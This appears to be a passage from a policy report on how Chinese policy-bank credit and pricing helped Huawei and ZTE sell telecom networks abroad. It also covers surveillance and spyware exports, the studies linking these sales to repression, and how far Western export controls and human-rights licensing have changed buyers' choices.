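Both companies could draw on China's policy banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, which lend in support of government aims. A policy bank can lend to a foreign operator to buy Chinese equipment, or to the manufacturer, which then lets the operator pay over many years. In 2009 the China Development Bank provided $30 billion in export credit to Huawei and $15 billion to ZTE, according to E-International Relations' *China's Telecommunications Boom in Africa*. Li Ruogu, president of the Export-Import Bank, said such facilities had below-market rates.

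Huawei's equipment was also cheap. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025), a study of the company's overseas projects, puts its prices at up to 30 percent below competitors', partly because of state subsidies. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), a Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match Huawei's terms, though Samsung sells competing equipment and had an interest in saying this. Quality also helped Huawei succeed. It was a pioneer in antenna systems that strengthen 5G signals, and operators' technology chiefs still think highly of its products, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei* (2025).

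In 2009 Huawei gave Indonesia's state-owned operator, PT Telkom, a $300 million supplier credit, a loan from the seller to cover the purchase price. In 2020 it promised to train 100,000 Indonesians in computing and telecoms, and by 2022 it was the country's largest provider of telecom equipment. An operator whose engineers have learned one company's systems has a reason to keep buying from it.

Carter and Carter also looked at which countries received Huawei projects between 2000 and 2017. Larger and poorer countries received more, as did those that already had Chinese aid. After accounting for such factors, they found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive projects, and resource-rich countries were no more likely than others. This pattern is more consistent with buyers looking for cheap connections than with a Chinese plan to equip dictators.

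Beijing later named this business the Digital Silk Road, the technology part of its Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure. The Tony Blair Institute estimates that the two policy banks committed $79 billion to such projects between 2008 and 2019, and describes Western infrastructure support as too slow and expensive to compete. Tugendhat and Voo (2021) found in *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* that China lent more for technology projects in Africa before launching the Digital Silk Road than afterwards.

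Buyers mainly gained wider internet access. In a London School of Economics thesis on Algeria and Egypt, El Kadi found that Chinese firms had helped expand access and increasingly passed on management skills, but their contribution to local technological upgrading was mixed at best.

### Ethiopia's $1.5 billion from ZTE

At a China–Africa summit in 2006, Ethiopia's state-owned operator, later renamed Ethio Telecom, agreed to buy all its equipment from ZTE for three years. The agreement was worth $1.9 billion, and ZTE lent the operator $1.53 billion of it. The terms appear in AidData, a database of Chinese overseas lending at the College of William & Mary.

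Ethiopia had 16.75 years to repay ZTE, with no principal due for the first 3.25. It paid interest at one percentage point above LIBOR, then the benchmark rate for loans between banks. ZTE had funded the deal by borrowing from the China Development Bank, reportedly at 1.5 points above LIBOR and for only ten years. On those terms, ZTE lost half a point in interest, or nearly $8 million a year on the full sum, and had to finish repaying the bank years before Ethiopia had to finish repaying ZTE.

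A manufacturer can afford such a loan if it earns enough on the equipment, and Ethiopia had little protection against overpaying. The World Bank found no evidence of a competitive tender, a commercial reason for giving one supplier so large a contract, or an effective way to hold ZTE to its prices and technical promises. The operator had also failed to tell other suppliers what financing it required, according to a report by HumanIPO, an African technology news site, on a World Bank study of corruption in Ethiopia. Ethiopia did not ask Western lenders for a comparable offer, though Sharma argues, perhaps correctly, that none would have made one.

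ZTE's credit did not require Ethiopia to liberalise its economy, so the state could keep its telecom monopoly. This mattered to the government as much as the interest rate did. The main condition was that the operator buy everything from ZTE for three years.

Ethiopia went from fewer than 1.2 million mobile subscribers in September 2007 to around 17.5 million in 2012. ZTE also trained 1,000 Ethiopian engineers, according to AidData's *ZTE trains 1,000 communication engineers in Ethiopia*. Internet access lagged far behind. ZTE had pledged a million internet subscribers by 2010, but there were about 221,000 at the end of 2012, three times as many as in 2009.

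The state also kept control of the network. A single government-owned company still carried every call and web request in the country, which made them much easier to monitor or block. When Ethiopia signed its next Chinese contract in 2013, The Economist's *Out of reach* described the government's aims as cheap loans and more control over its citizens.

The loan proved hard to repay, and the two sides later moved the final payment from 2023 to 2028. In January 2008 Ethiopia's anti-corruption commission charged a former chief executive of the operator and 26 other former executives over $154 million of contracts for equipment it considered low-quality. AidData treats the connection between these charges and the ZTE project as circumstantial.

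For the 2013 expansion, which brought 4G to the capital and 3G to the rest of the country, Ethiopia divided the country into zones and gave seven to Huawei and others to ZTE, under a $1.6 billion contract that AidData also records. Each company offered $800 million in credit. ZTE then changed its prices, and the government warned that it might withdraw. Capacity's *ZTE could lose Ethio Telecom contract* cites people familiar with the dispute who said the operator had already moved some of the work to Huawei and was talking to Ericsson and Nokia. ZTE's $800 million credit fell through, and in December 2014 the two sides signed a new one for $300 million, according to AidData.

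Ethiopia regained some bargaining power by keeping a second supplier available. It had less choice over financing, since both suppliers relied on Chinese credit.

### What it costs to leave

The supplier that built a network can charge more than a rival to extend it. Suppose a rival offers to extend a network for $100 million, and using its equipment would cost the operator another $30 million for retraining, new software and connecting the two systems. The existing supplier can keep the contract at any price below $130 million. If the operator already runs equipment from both companies, the extra cost may be only $5 million, so the existing supplier has to stay below $105 million. Running two systems has its own costs, which an operator in Ethiopia's position accepts to gain bargaining power.

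Removing a supplier altogether has proved expensive for the United States. Congress decided that Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural American networks was a security risk and set aside $1.9 billion to replace it. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. According to Sharma, the work was still unfinished after six years.

The $4.98 billion overstates the cost of switching, because operators get new equipment in place of old and have little reason to economise when the government pays. But it covers only rural networks in a rich country, and it is still more than three times what ZTE lent Ethiopia for a national network. A government that needed ZTE's credit to build its network could not pay a similar bill without finding another generous lender.

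Large European operators have moved slowly too. In 2020 the Spanish company Telefónica told an American official that its networks in Brazil and Germany would soon be free of Chinese equipment. Five years later it was still a big Huawei customer in both countries, according to IEEE ComSoc. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, told analysts in 2025 that replacing Chinese suppliers in Europe no longer looked like an opportunity.

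### Whether export controls sent buyers to China

During the Cold War, the Western allies' export-control committee, CoCom, restricted sales of advanced telecom equipment to the Soviet bloc and China. This may have given China a reason to build its own industry, and ZTE and Huawei both began in the 1980s. But the new companies had plenty of foreign competition at home, because foreign manufacturers sold telephone exchanges to China in the 1980s and 1990s. CoCom also does not explain why Ethiopia chose ZTE in 2006. It had ended 12 years earlier, and no rule kept Ethiopia from buying Swedish or Finnish base stations.

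From the mid-1990s, Western manufacturers were free to sell ordinary network equipment to most developing countries, and they tried to. Bizcommunity reported that ZTE beat Motorola, Nokia, Ericsson, Alcatel and Huawei to a $29 million contract to expand Ethiopia's mobile network from 50,000 to 200,000 lines. Western firms lost customers in this period because rivals offered cheaper products and better credit, not because of export controls.

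A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Western lenders often wanted economic reforms in return for their money, which gave buyers who disliked these terms a reason to go elsewhere, just as the conditions of an export licence can. The effect on the buyer may be similar, but the remedy is different, because abolishing every US telecom export control in 2005 would not have given Ethiopia a better loan offer.

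In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricted its supply of American parts and software. In 2020 BIS extended the restriction to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, which cut Huawei off from the factories that make the most advanced chips. These controls applied to Huawei's inputs, so an operator in Kenya could still buy from Huawei, or from Ericsson or Nokia on the same terms as before. The restrictions could affect the operator's choice only by making Huawei's equipment worse, more expensive or harder to get, or by raising doubts about future supplies.

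Export controls seem to have done little to reduce Huawei's sales of network equipment, which depends less than phones do on the newest chips. According to IEEE ComSoc, these sales appear to have suffered only in countries that imposed their own restrictions. Huawei's total sales in 2024 were just 4 percent below those of 2020, before the sanctions took full effect.

### Huawei's share outside China

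Huawei dominates its home market, so its worldwide share is a poor measure of its position in third countries. Comparable public figures for its share outside China before 2019 are hard to find, but later estimates from the market-research firm Dell'Oro show a decline and then a recovery. Huawei had 18 percent in 2021, and Dell'Oro analyst Stefan Pongratz said the American campaign was affecting its position (TelecomTV, *$100 billion telecom equipment market grew 7% in 2021*). It had 18 percent again the next year, and Pongratz thought it had "lost some ground" (TelecomTV, *Huawei is still the world’s biggest telecom equipment vendor*). Its share before the listing was therefore probably higher.

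By the first half of 2025, Huawei led the global telecom equipment market with a 21 percent share (Kizhakedath, 2025, *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*). It gained share again in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points (IEEE ComSoc, 2026, *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates*). Part of that change came from demand for the optical and routing equipment that data centres use.

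| Share of telecom equipment revenue outside China | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | about 20% | about 20% |
| 2022 | 18% | 20% | 18% |
| First half of 2025 | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Huawei recovered in a smaller market, because some governments had restricted its equipment in the meantime. If, hypothetically, the countries newly closed to Huawei accounted for a tenth of sales outside China, it would need more than 23 percent of the remaining market to reach 21 percent overall. Any gains in the countries that stayed open are therefore larger than the overall share suggests.

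According to Dell'Oro in Signal Integrity Journal's *Cloud providers boost total telecom in 2025* (2026), one reason for these gains is that Huawei responded to the restrictions by concentrating on countries where it could still sell. If Huawei's equipment does carry worse safeguards, a ban in Europe may protect Europeans but lead Huawei to sell harder in Africa. We can't tell from the shares how much of this was due to the Entity List and how much to other countries' import bans, which arrived at about the same time.

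Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, warned in 2024 that the company would lose some contracts to Chinese competitors to protect its profit margin: "Don't expect us to be the most aggressive in the market." In 2025, Huawei was the largest supplier of mobile radio equipment in Asia and Oceania, in the Middle East and Africa, and in Latin America, while Ericsson was the largest in the world outside China as a whole, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026).

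Buyers had few other suppliers to choose from. Five companies receive 95 percent of the world's spending on mobile radio equipment. American officials had hoped that Open RAN, a set of designs that let an operator combine radio equipment from different makers, would create American competitors. Mavenir, perhaps the most promising of these, stopped making radio units during a debt restructuring in 2025.

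### What came with the equipment

Telephone networks almost everywhere include lawful interception, a feature that lets police listen to a line when they have legal authority. Non-Chinese companies supply it too. Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German company, acknowledged in 2009 that it had supplied Iran with the means to monitor local calls. A country can use the feature to investigate crimes or to pursue journalists, depending on who authorises its use and whether a court checks.

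Filtering is better documented for Huawei. Its networks generally include middleboxes, devices that sit between users and the websites they visit. Middleboxes with deep packet inspection can examine the contents of internet traffic as well as its destination, so an operator can use them to block particular sites or services. *China's Surveillance State* (Weber and Ververis, 2021) uses public internet scans and volunteers' tests of blocked websites to look for these devices. Researchers have found Huawei middleboxes in 72 countries, and operators in at least 18 of them used the devices for censorship.

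The number of countries rose to 18 from seven in a 2019 study, but Ververis told CPJ, a press-freedom group, that the researchers now had more data as well as more censorship to find. The researchers did not know whether operators favoured Huawei because it was cheap or because it was easy to use. The devices were also present in about 54 other countries with no documented case of censorship, so their presence does not mean that a government uses them to censor.

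Huawei's engineers have reportedly helped security services directly. Carter and Carter describe how Ugandan police, who shared an office with Huawei engineers, asked them to help operate spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who became a leading opponent of President Museveni. The engineers helped officials read encrypted messages and track Wine's location. In Zambia, engineers helped security forces intercept journalists' messages and locate the journalists, which led to arrests. These accounts rest mainly on a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, and Huawei denied them. The newspaper did not find that managers in China had approved the work, or that it depended on any feature unique to Huawei's equipment. The value exported in these cases was a supplier's willingness to help customers with whatever they asked for.

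Other values came through teaching and diplomacy. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, argues that China uses innovation centres and exchanges to present its model of internet governance as best practice. Huawei held a training summit in El Salvador in 2024, and *Dark Path* (2026), a study of Chinese investment there, treats the programme as a way to make students familiar with Huawei's products. American companies run similar training programmes, so what the courses teach matters more than the fact that a supplier runs them.

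In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, called New IP, at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms. Supporters said existing protocols could not guarantee connections fast and reliable enough for future services. Critics feared that New IP would move control from the edges of the network to its operators, and so to governments. Sharma argues that Huawei's dominance gave China the standing to make proposals like this. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that Chinese loans led countries to support Huawei. Tugendhat and Voo found very little relationship between Chinese technology lending in Africa and a group of African countries' public statement of support for Huawei at the agency in 2020.

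American officials worried most about espionage, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which China used a Huawei backdoor for state spying. *Dark Path* says no public information proves Huawei's involvement in espionage, but warns that Chinese law could compel the company to cooperate. Governments may know of cases they have not disclosed. A buyer with only public evidence can reasonably treat espionage as a risk, but the interception and filtering, which the buyer's own government controls, are better documented.

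### Studies of network equipment and repression

Carter and Carter studied whether Huawei's projects increase repression. They combined AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries with scores from V-Dem, which has experts rate each country's political conditions every year. The scores cover website blocking, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online posts.

Countries with Huawei projects were larger and poorer than those without, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. Carter and Carter instead estimated how each recipient's scores would have moved without Huawei, using countries that had no projects and the recipient's own record over at least five earlier years. They took the difference between this estimate and the actual score as the project's effect.

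In autocracies, projects worth at least $1 million raised the score for website blocking by 0.40, about 18 percent of the gap between the average autocracy (0.94) and the average democracy (−1.28). Shutdowns and social media monitoring rose by similar amounts, and arrests by about half as much.

Carter and Carter report no clear or consistent effect in democracies. They point to Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, where prosecutors raided the president's offices in 2020 over a unit that had collected confidential personal data, and the president closed the unit. But their estimates are less conclusive than their summary. For projects of at least $250,000, social media monitoring rose by 0.21 in democracies and 0.28 in autocracies, and the margins of error overlap heavily. Website blocking also rose slightly in democracies in most versions of the test.

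Several checks support the study's main result. General growth in internet and telephone connections did not have the same effect. Neither did Chinese aid, arms or official loans, so the experts were probably not just giving worse scores to countries close to Beijing. Data from the American organisation Freedom House led to similar conclusions.

Carter and Carter acknowledge that the records of Huawei's projects are a weak point. Contracts are often secret, and the data do not distinguish camera networks from training courses. The 153 projects total about $1.6 billion, roughly the size of ZTE's one loan to Ethiopia. The largest recipient is Indonesia, with $391 million, so the study cannot have fully counted Huawei's $800 million credit to Ethiopia in 2013, which AidData records separately. Carter and Carter argue that such omissions make their estimates too low, because some countries in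 the comparison group had Huawei equipment. That is right if the omissions are unrelated to repression, but secretive governments may also be more repressive.

The government's intentions are a harder problem. A ruler who plans to block websites next year may buy the equipment this year, and the scores will then rise even if another supplier's equipment would have worked as well. Matching countries on their past records can't reveal such a plan.

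*Connect First, then Suppress* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing suppliers, though it studies aid projects rather than equipment brands. Chinese aid for communications was associated with less internet freedom in the receiving countries, especially autocracies, while aid from the World Bank and the United States was not. *Chinese Overseas Foreign Direct Investment and Online Digital Freedom in Developing Countries* (2024) reports a similar contrast for investment in up to 112 countries from 2003 to 2019. Investment by Chinese companies was associated with four kinds of limits on online freedom, while other foreign investment gave different results. However, the study's measure of Chinese investment includes mines and factories as well as telecoms.

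Both contrasts could reflect the supplier's influence or differences between the governments that choose each supplier. If governments that want control avoid World Bank money because of its conditions, Chinese projects will end up in more repressive places whatever equipment they use. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare similar governments that bought similar networks from Huawei and from Ericsson for reasons unrelated to their plans for the police.

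## How buyers' demand shaped surveillance exports

A telecom contract is weak evidence of whether a government planned to watch anyone, because a ministry may buy base stations only to improve phone coverage. Surveillance equipment is made to watch people, but police can use the same camera network to catch robbers or identify protesters. Governments with either aim have had many sellers to choose from.

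### What governments buy, and who sells it

The largest systems are police camera networks, such as Huawei's "Safe City". Cameras, number-plate readers and criminal records feed a single platform. Software searches it for faces or vehicles, and officers follow the results from a command centre. Greitens (2020) reports in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* that some cities have combined Chinese and Western equipment in one system.

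These networks vary widely in size. Carter and Carter describe a Ugandan project with 20 cameras at ten points in the capital, which Huawei was finishing in 2016. Three years later, Uganda ordered a $126 million face-recognition system from the same company. Cameroon's government announced a Huawei contract for 1,500 cameras and nine command centres on the front page of a state newspaper, during a conflict in the country's English-speaking regions.

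Spyware infects an individual's phone, copies its messages and can switch on its microphone. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Network inspection equipment examines a whole country's traffic at once, using the same deep packet inspection as Huawei's middleboxes.

Suppliers from several blocs can contribute to one government's surveillance. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traced an interception system there to the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion. An official enters a phone number and gets the user's calls, texts and location, and the system can cover more than four million people at a time. The official can see which encrypted websites someone visits, but encryption, whose spread Washington once tried to slow, keeps the pages unreadable. The country's national firewall uses Chinese technology with components from Niagara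 Networks in the United States and Thales in France.

### Counting the countries

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) gave the first widely used count of these systems. Feldstein searched news reports, company documents and other public sources for 176 countries, and found that at least 75 were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32, so at least 20 countries had bought from both. Huawei supplied 50 countries. Japan's NEC, the largest supplier outside China, supplied 14, and IBM supplied 11.

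About 51 percent of advanced democracies in the index used surveillance technology, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. The index did not distinguish lawful uses from abuses, or a single pilot project from a national network, so these figures don't show that democracies were more repressive.

Carnegie's AI surveillance count was bound to miss systems because one full-time researcher and some volunteers did the work. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, argued in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the paper greatly understated the reach of Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker. Feldstein's 2022 update listed 97 of 179 countries as using AI surveillance. In *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2022) also named cheaper components as a reason for the spread.

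Estimates of how many countries use Chinese surveillance technology vary widely. Within about a year, reports by American and Australian research groups put the number at 18, 43 and 52, while Huawei advertised Safe City projects in more than 100. Greitens' team counted only full police platforms, leaving out cities that had bought only Chinese cameras, and found such platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Most were adopted in the last few years of that period.

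### Why cities and ministries buy Chinese systems

Few countries have leading companies in this market, as Peterson and Hoffman (2022) note, so most governments that want such a system have to import it. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, and that a country's level of democracy made little difference. Projects appeared in France and Germany as well as in Uganda, Laos and Saudi Arabia.

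The buyer is often a city or regional official who cares more about reducing murders and attracting investors than about foreign policy. Officials in Kenya and Ecuador, for example, justified their purchases as crime control.

In 2018 the Philippine interior ministry agreed with Huawei and a Chinese construction company to build a 12,000-camera network, aiming to cut crime by 15 percent and response times by 25 percent. The Export-Import Bank of China offered to lend about 94 percent of the nearly $400 million cost. IBM reportedly had "smart city" projects in three other Philippine cities, so the government knew of an American alternative. Philippine legislators objected that Chinese law could force Huawei to hand over data, and the interior secretary replied that only Filipinos would manage the data. After public objections in Malta, the Safe City company there made a similar promise and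 added that Huawei would have no direct access, even for technical support.

In both cases, public opposition led the buyer to offer a safeguard that the supplier had not. Nobody has shown that such promises are common, though, and Huawei has sometimes resisted public scrutiny. Carter and Carter report that its contract in Mauritius required the police and the national operator to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions.

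Beijing also promotes the trade. Feldstein names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not have obtained the technology without cheap Chinese loans. Since 2006 China has signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries, according to the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025). China has also built police training centres in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan.

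The International Republican Institute's *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* found no apparent unified Chinese strategy to export repression. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) describes buyers pursuing local ambitions while Chinese promotion influences which tools they adopt.

It is still unclear whether the systems reduce crime. Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence from outside China, only companies' success stories and critics' examples of abuse. Both could be accurate, since police can use the same cameras to solve more robberies and to follow opposition leaders.

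### Face-recognition exports and political unrest

The most detailed evidence on buyers comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They began with the 1,300 references behind Feldstein's index and confirmed that 313 described a real international deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of surveillance companies, including those in a financial database of 2,878 firms. This produced a list of 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Of the world's 100 largest economies, China had sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

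To account for China's large overall exports, Beraja and colleagues compared each exporter's face-recognition sales with its trade in 16 other categories of advanced goods. After this adjustment, China was 47 percentage points more likely than other countries to sell face recognition to a given buyer. It was also 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such difference.

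The average number of deals per country shows how much of the market lay outside both powers.

| Average face-recognition deals per buying country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Chinese companies made about a quarter of the sales to the less democratic group, American companies about a tenth, and companies from other countries nearly two-thirds. These are counts of announced deals, and a deal could cover anything from a bridge's security cameras to a police network. Dollar values are available for only about 5 percent of the deals. Among those, the median Chinese and non-Chinese contracts were similar, at a little over $20 million.

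Part of China's advantage comes from its companies' work for the police. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that companies with public-security contracts gained access to government data, such as street-camera video, for training their software, and later became more likely to export. The needs of Chinese police therefore helped shape the product that foreign buyers get. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese face recognition, so aid did not explain the pattern. Loans may still have decided particular sales, as they probably did in the Philippines.

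Beraja and colleagues also checked whether governments bought more when people protested, using a database of news reports to measure each country's unrest every year. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point increase in the chance of a Chinese deal that year. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. The margins of error on the estimates reach roughly to zero. The yearly data also can't show whether a contract came before or after protests in the same year, but purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest.

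Countries that bought Chinese surveillance systems during unrest tended to hold less free and fair elections afterward. Beraja and colleagues interpret the purchases and the decline in election quality as results of the same decision to tighten control, and don't claim that the systems caused the decline. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought American systems during unrest showed a similar decline, although the estimate is less precise.

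The last comparison is weaker. Only one of the 21 countries that bought heavily during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If both groups were equally likely to become consolidated democracies, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

These results seem to conflict with Carter and Carter's finding that regime type did not predict which countries received Huawei projects. But most of those projects were telecom networks, which every government wants. Face recognition is a more specialised purchase and is more closely connected to policing.

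### Hikvision and the 2019 listings

In October 2019 BIS put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public-security bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

Like Huawei's listing that May, this listing restricted the companies' American supplies rather than their customers, so no buyer in a third country had to go without or switch suppliers. Sales don't seem to have suffered much. Hikvision's reported annual revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. Most cameras need only ordinary chips, which many companies make.

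The listing did not stop surveillance in China either. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, used Chinese government and corporate records to map purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and concluded that the procurement networks were designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. The listing publicly named the companies involved in the abuses and stopped some American firms from supplying them. Those effects may justify it, but they are not the same as reducing the number of camera networks.

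### NSO Group and the market for spyware

In November 2021 BIS listed NSO Group and a smaller Israeli company, Candiru, because governments had used their spyware against journalists, activists and officials. Like the Hikvision listing, this restricted NSO's supplies rather than its sales. Israel's defence ministry, which licenses spyware exports, had more control over who could buy the spyware. The same month, it reportedly cut the list of countries that Israeli cyber companies could sell to from 102 to 37. Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those removed.

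NSO shrank as a result of the pressure. In August 2022 it replaced its chief executive, laid off about 100 employees and said it would concentrate on members of NATO. Buyers that Israel had refused could turn to other companies, as some governments already had. In December 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the phone of Ayman Nour, an exiled Egyptian politician, had been carrying Pegasus and a rival product, Predator, at the same time, and concluded that two different governments were responsible. Predator came from Intellexa, a group of companies with operations in Greece. BIS did not list Intellexa until July 2023.

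India looked for an alternative to NSO's spyware more because of embarrassment than because it had been refused a sale. In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Indian officials were looking for spyware from less notorious companies, with a budget of up to $120 million. If the report is right, bad publicity alone can push a non-aligned buyer to a less-known supplier, which journalists may also find harder to watch.

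Another Israeli company, Paragon, presented itself as the careful alternative that sold only to democratic governments. In January 2025 WhatsApp notified about 90 users, including a journalist and migrant-rescue activists in Italy, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. Paragon then ended its Italian contracts. Later that year U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a contract with the company. Selling only to democracies doesn't prevent abuse, but Paragon could still withdraw its product when it disapproved of how a customer used it.

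Governments keep spyware contracts secret, so nobody can reliably calculate what share of NSO's lost customers switched to other vendors. In the known cases, substitutes were available, mostly from Israeli or European suppliers, and some buyers used several at once.

### Europe's rules and the human-rights pledges

The European Union's revised dual-use regulation took effect in September 2021. Its most original provision covers surveillance products that are not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence if its government tells it that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own checks turn up such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The provision applies to products designed for covert surveillance through information and telecom systems, such as interception equipment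 and spyware. It generally does not apply to ordinary street cameras.

The regulation depends on national officials, who disclose little. When Amnesty International asked Germany's export-control office about the equipment in Pakistan, the office acknowledged the letter but did not answer the questions. According to the IETF's *Shadows of control*, slides from a presentation to internet engineers, the German government also refused to tell parliament about licences for Utimaco and Datafusion. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials refused any buyer, or whether a refused buyer went elsewhere.

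Licensing officers also find it harder to connect a new application with an old abuse each time a surveillance company changes its name, owner or headquarters. Datafusion, for example, was once part of Nokia Siemens Networks, which had supplied Iran with monitoring equipment, and later traded as Trovicor. Its new owners are the executives behind Nexa Technologies, formerly Amesys, a French company that had sold internet surveillance to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. The business now sells from the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the EU regulation.

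American rules moved in the same direction. In October 2020 BIS told its officials to consider human rights when reviewing nearly all licence applications. In March 2023 the United States and about two dozen other governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct, promising to weigh human rights in licensing decisions. China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates were not among them. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed to control "intrusion software" in 2013. A refused buyer can still go to any supplier outside these agreements, and outsiders cannot check whether members keep a pledge if licensing decisions are not published.

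### Sandvine's reform and Pakistan's new firewall

Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network inspection equipment, is the clearest case of a supplier that changed under pressure. The US Bureau of Industry and Security added it to the Entity List in February 2024, after governments had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship, and removed it that October (*Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024). By then Sandvine had left 32 countries that the Commerce Department considered undemocratic and was leaving 24 more, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*. It had also begun monitoring its remaining customers for misuse.

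In *Proceed with caution* (2024), the digital-rights group Access Now welcomed Sandvine's reforms but warned against removing companies from the US Entity List before they had proved that the changes would last. Sandvine needed American technology and wanted Western customers, so the listing gave Washington strong leverage over it. Chinese surveillance companies depend less on both.

In 2018, Pakistan's telecom regulator put out a tender for a web monitoring system that could search the internet for keywords and block "immoral" material. Sandvine's technology could block sites but couldn't do everything the regulator wanted. Sandvine left in 2023, and the Chinese company Geedge Networks soon replaced it, apparently reusing some of Sandvine's equipment. Lock-in usually protects the first supplier, but the equipment Sandvine left behind made it easier to switch.

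Sandvine pulled out of Pakistan several months before the American listing, so the listing can't have caused the switch. Public scrutiny of its work there is a more likely cause. The example still helps in judging export controls, because a forced exit would have left the regulator with the same choices.

Amnesty International believes Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's own censorship system. Its evidence includes company documents from a September 2025 leak that *Exporting the Great Firewall* calls the first verifiable technical evidence of how China develops its internet controls. The documents also record customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar. They don't show how many of the other countries Sandvine left found a replacement, and one well-documented switch among 56 departures is too little evidence to estimate how often that happened.

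### Would refused buyers have found a tool anyway?

The wider data give little support to sellers' frequent argument that if they refuse a customer, a less careful company will take the contract, although Pakistan fits this claim. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, three had announced limits on face-recognition sales. Microsoft was the first, in 2018, and its ban covered police departments. Google stopped selling to governments, while IBM based its decisions on the type of regime.

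Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese exports already tilted towards autocracies in deals from before 2018, so these refusals probably don't fully explain the tilt. American companies had also favoured mature democracies even more strongly in those years. The Chinese tilt was smaller in the earlier deals, so the refusals may have had some effect. But the test leaves out more than half of the deals, and it concerns companies' own policies rather than government controls.

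The argument also depends on the departing seller having been careful. Amnesty International found that Pakistani law gives no real protection against mass surveillance, so neither version of the firewall had adequate safeguards. By the earlier ratio, replacing one supplier with an equally careless one could not have increased the number of poorly safeguarded systems, but it could have made this system more powerful.

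Refusing to sell to a customer does more harm where a careful seller would have made a difference, such as in a city where courts and newspapers could hold the police to the terms of a contract. A ban on a whole country stops sales to those customers as well as to the secret police.

Some sellers and officials also argue that a government determined to repress its people will find a tool regardless of what others do. The timing of purchases during unrest supports this argument, as does the decline in elections among buyers of American systems. Pakistan wanted a firewall before Geedge offered one. But a government that wants a tool may not be able to use it. Carter and Carter cite Feldstein's research on governments that imported surveillance technology and then struggled to operate it, and Ugandan police reportedly needed Huawei's engineers to work their spyware. A shortage of money or skilled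 staff can make a refusal to sell effective for years, particularly in poor countries.

The argument that customers would always have found a tool applies to suppliers in both blocs. If it is right, Huawei and Geedge did no more harm than Sandvine or NSO, because each company's customers could have bought from another.

Demand for tools of repression explains purchases of firewalls and spyware better than it explains purchases by a mayor who wants fewer robberies. Such a mayor has no particular need for software that can single out protesters, and may accept whatever settings come with the cheapest acceptable offer. The supplier's defaults and the loan terms may then matter more than any plan to repress, and a better offer could change the outcome without an export control.

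### How a face-recognition standard spreads without a sale

Values can also reach a buyer before it has chosen a supplier. The International Telecommunication Union publishes technical standards that companies and governments help write. The standards are voluntary, but a country without the staff to draft its own rules can copy them into a law or a tender. According to the news site Semafor, Chinese companies have helped shape the agency's standards for face recognition and surveillance, and many developing countries have adopted them. Semafor doesn't name the countries.

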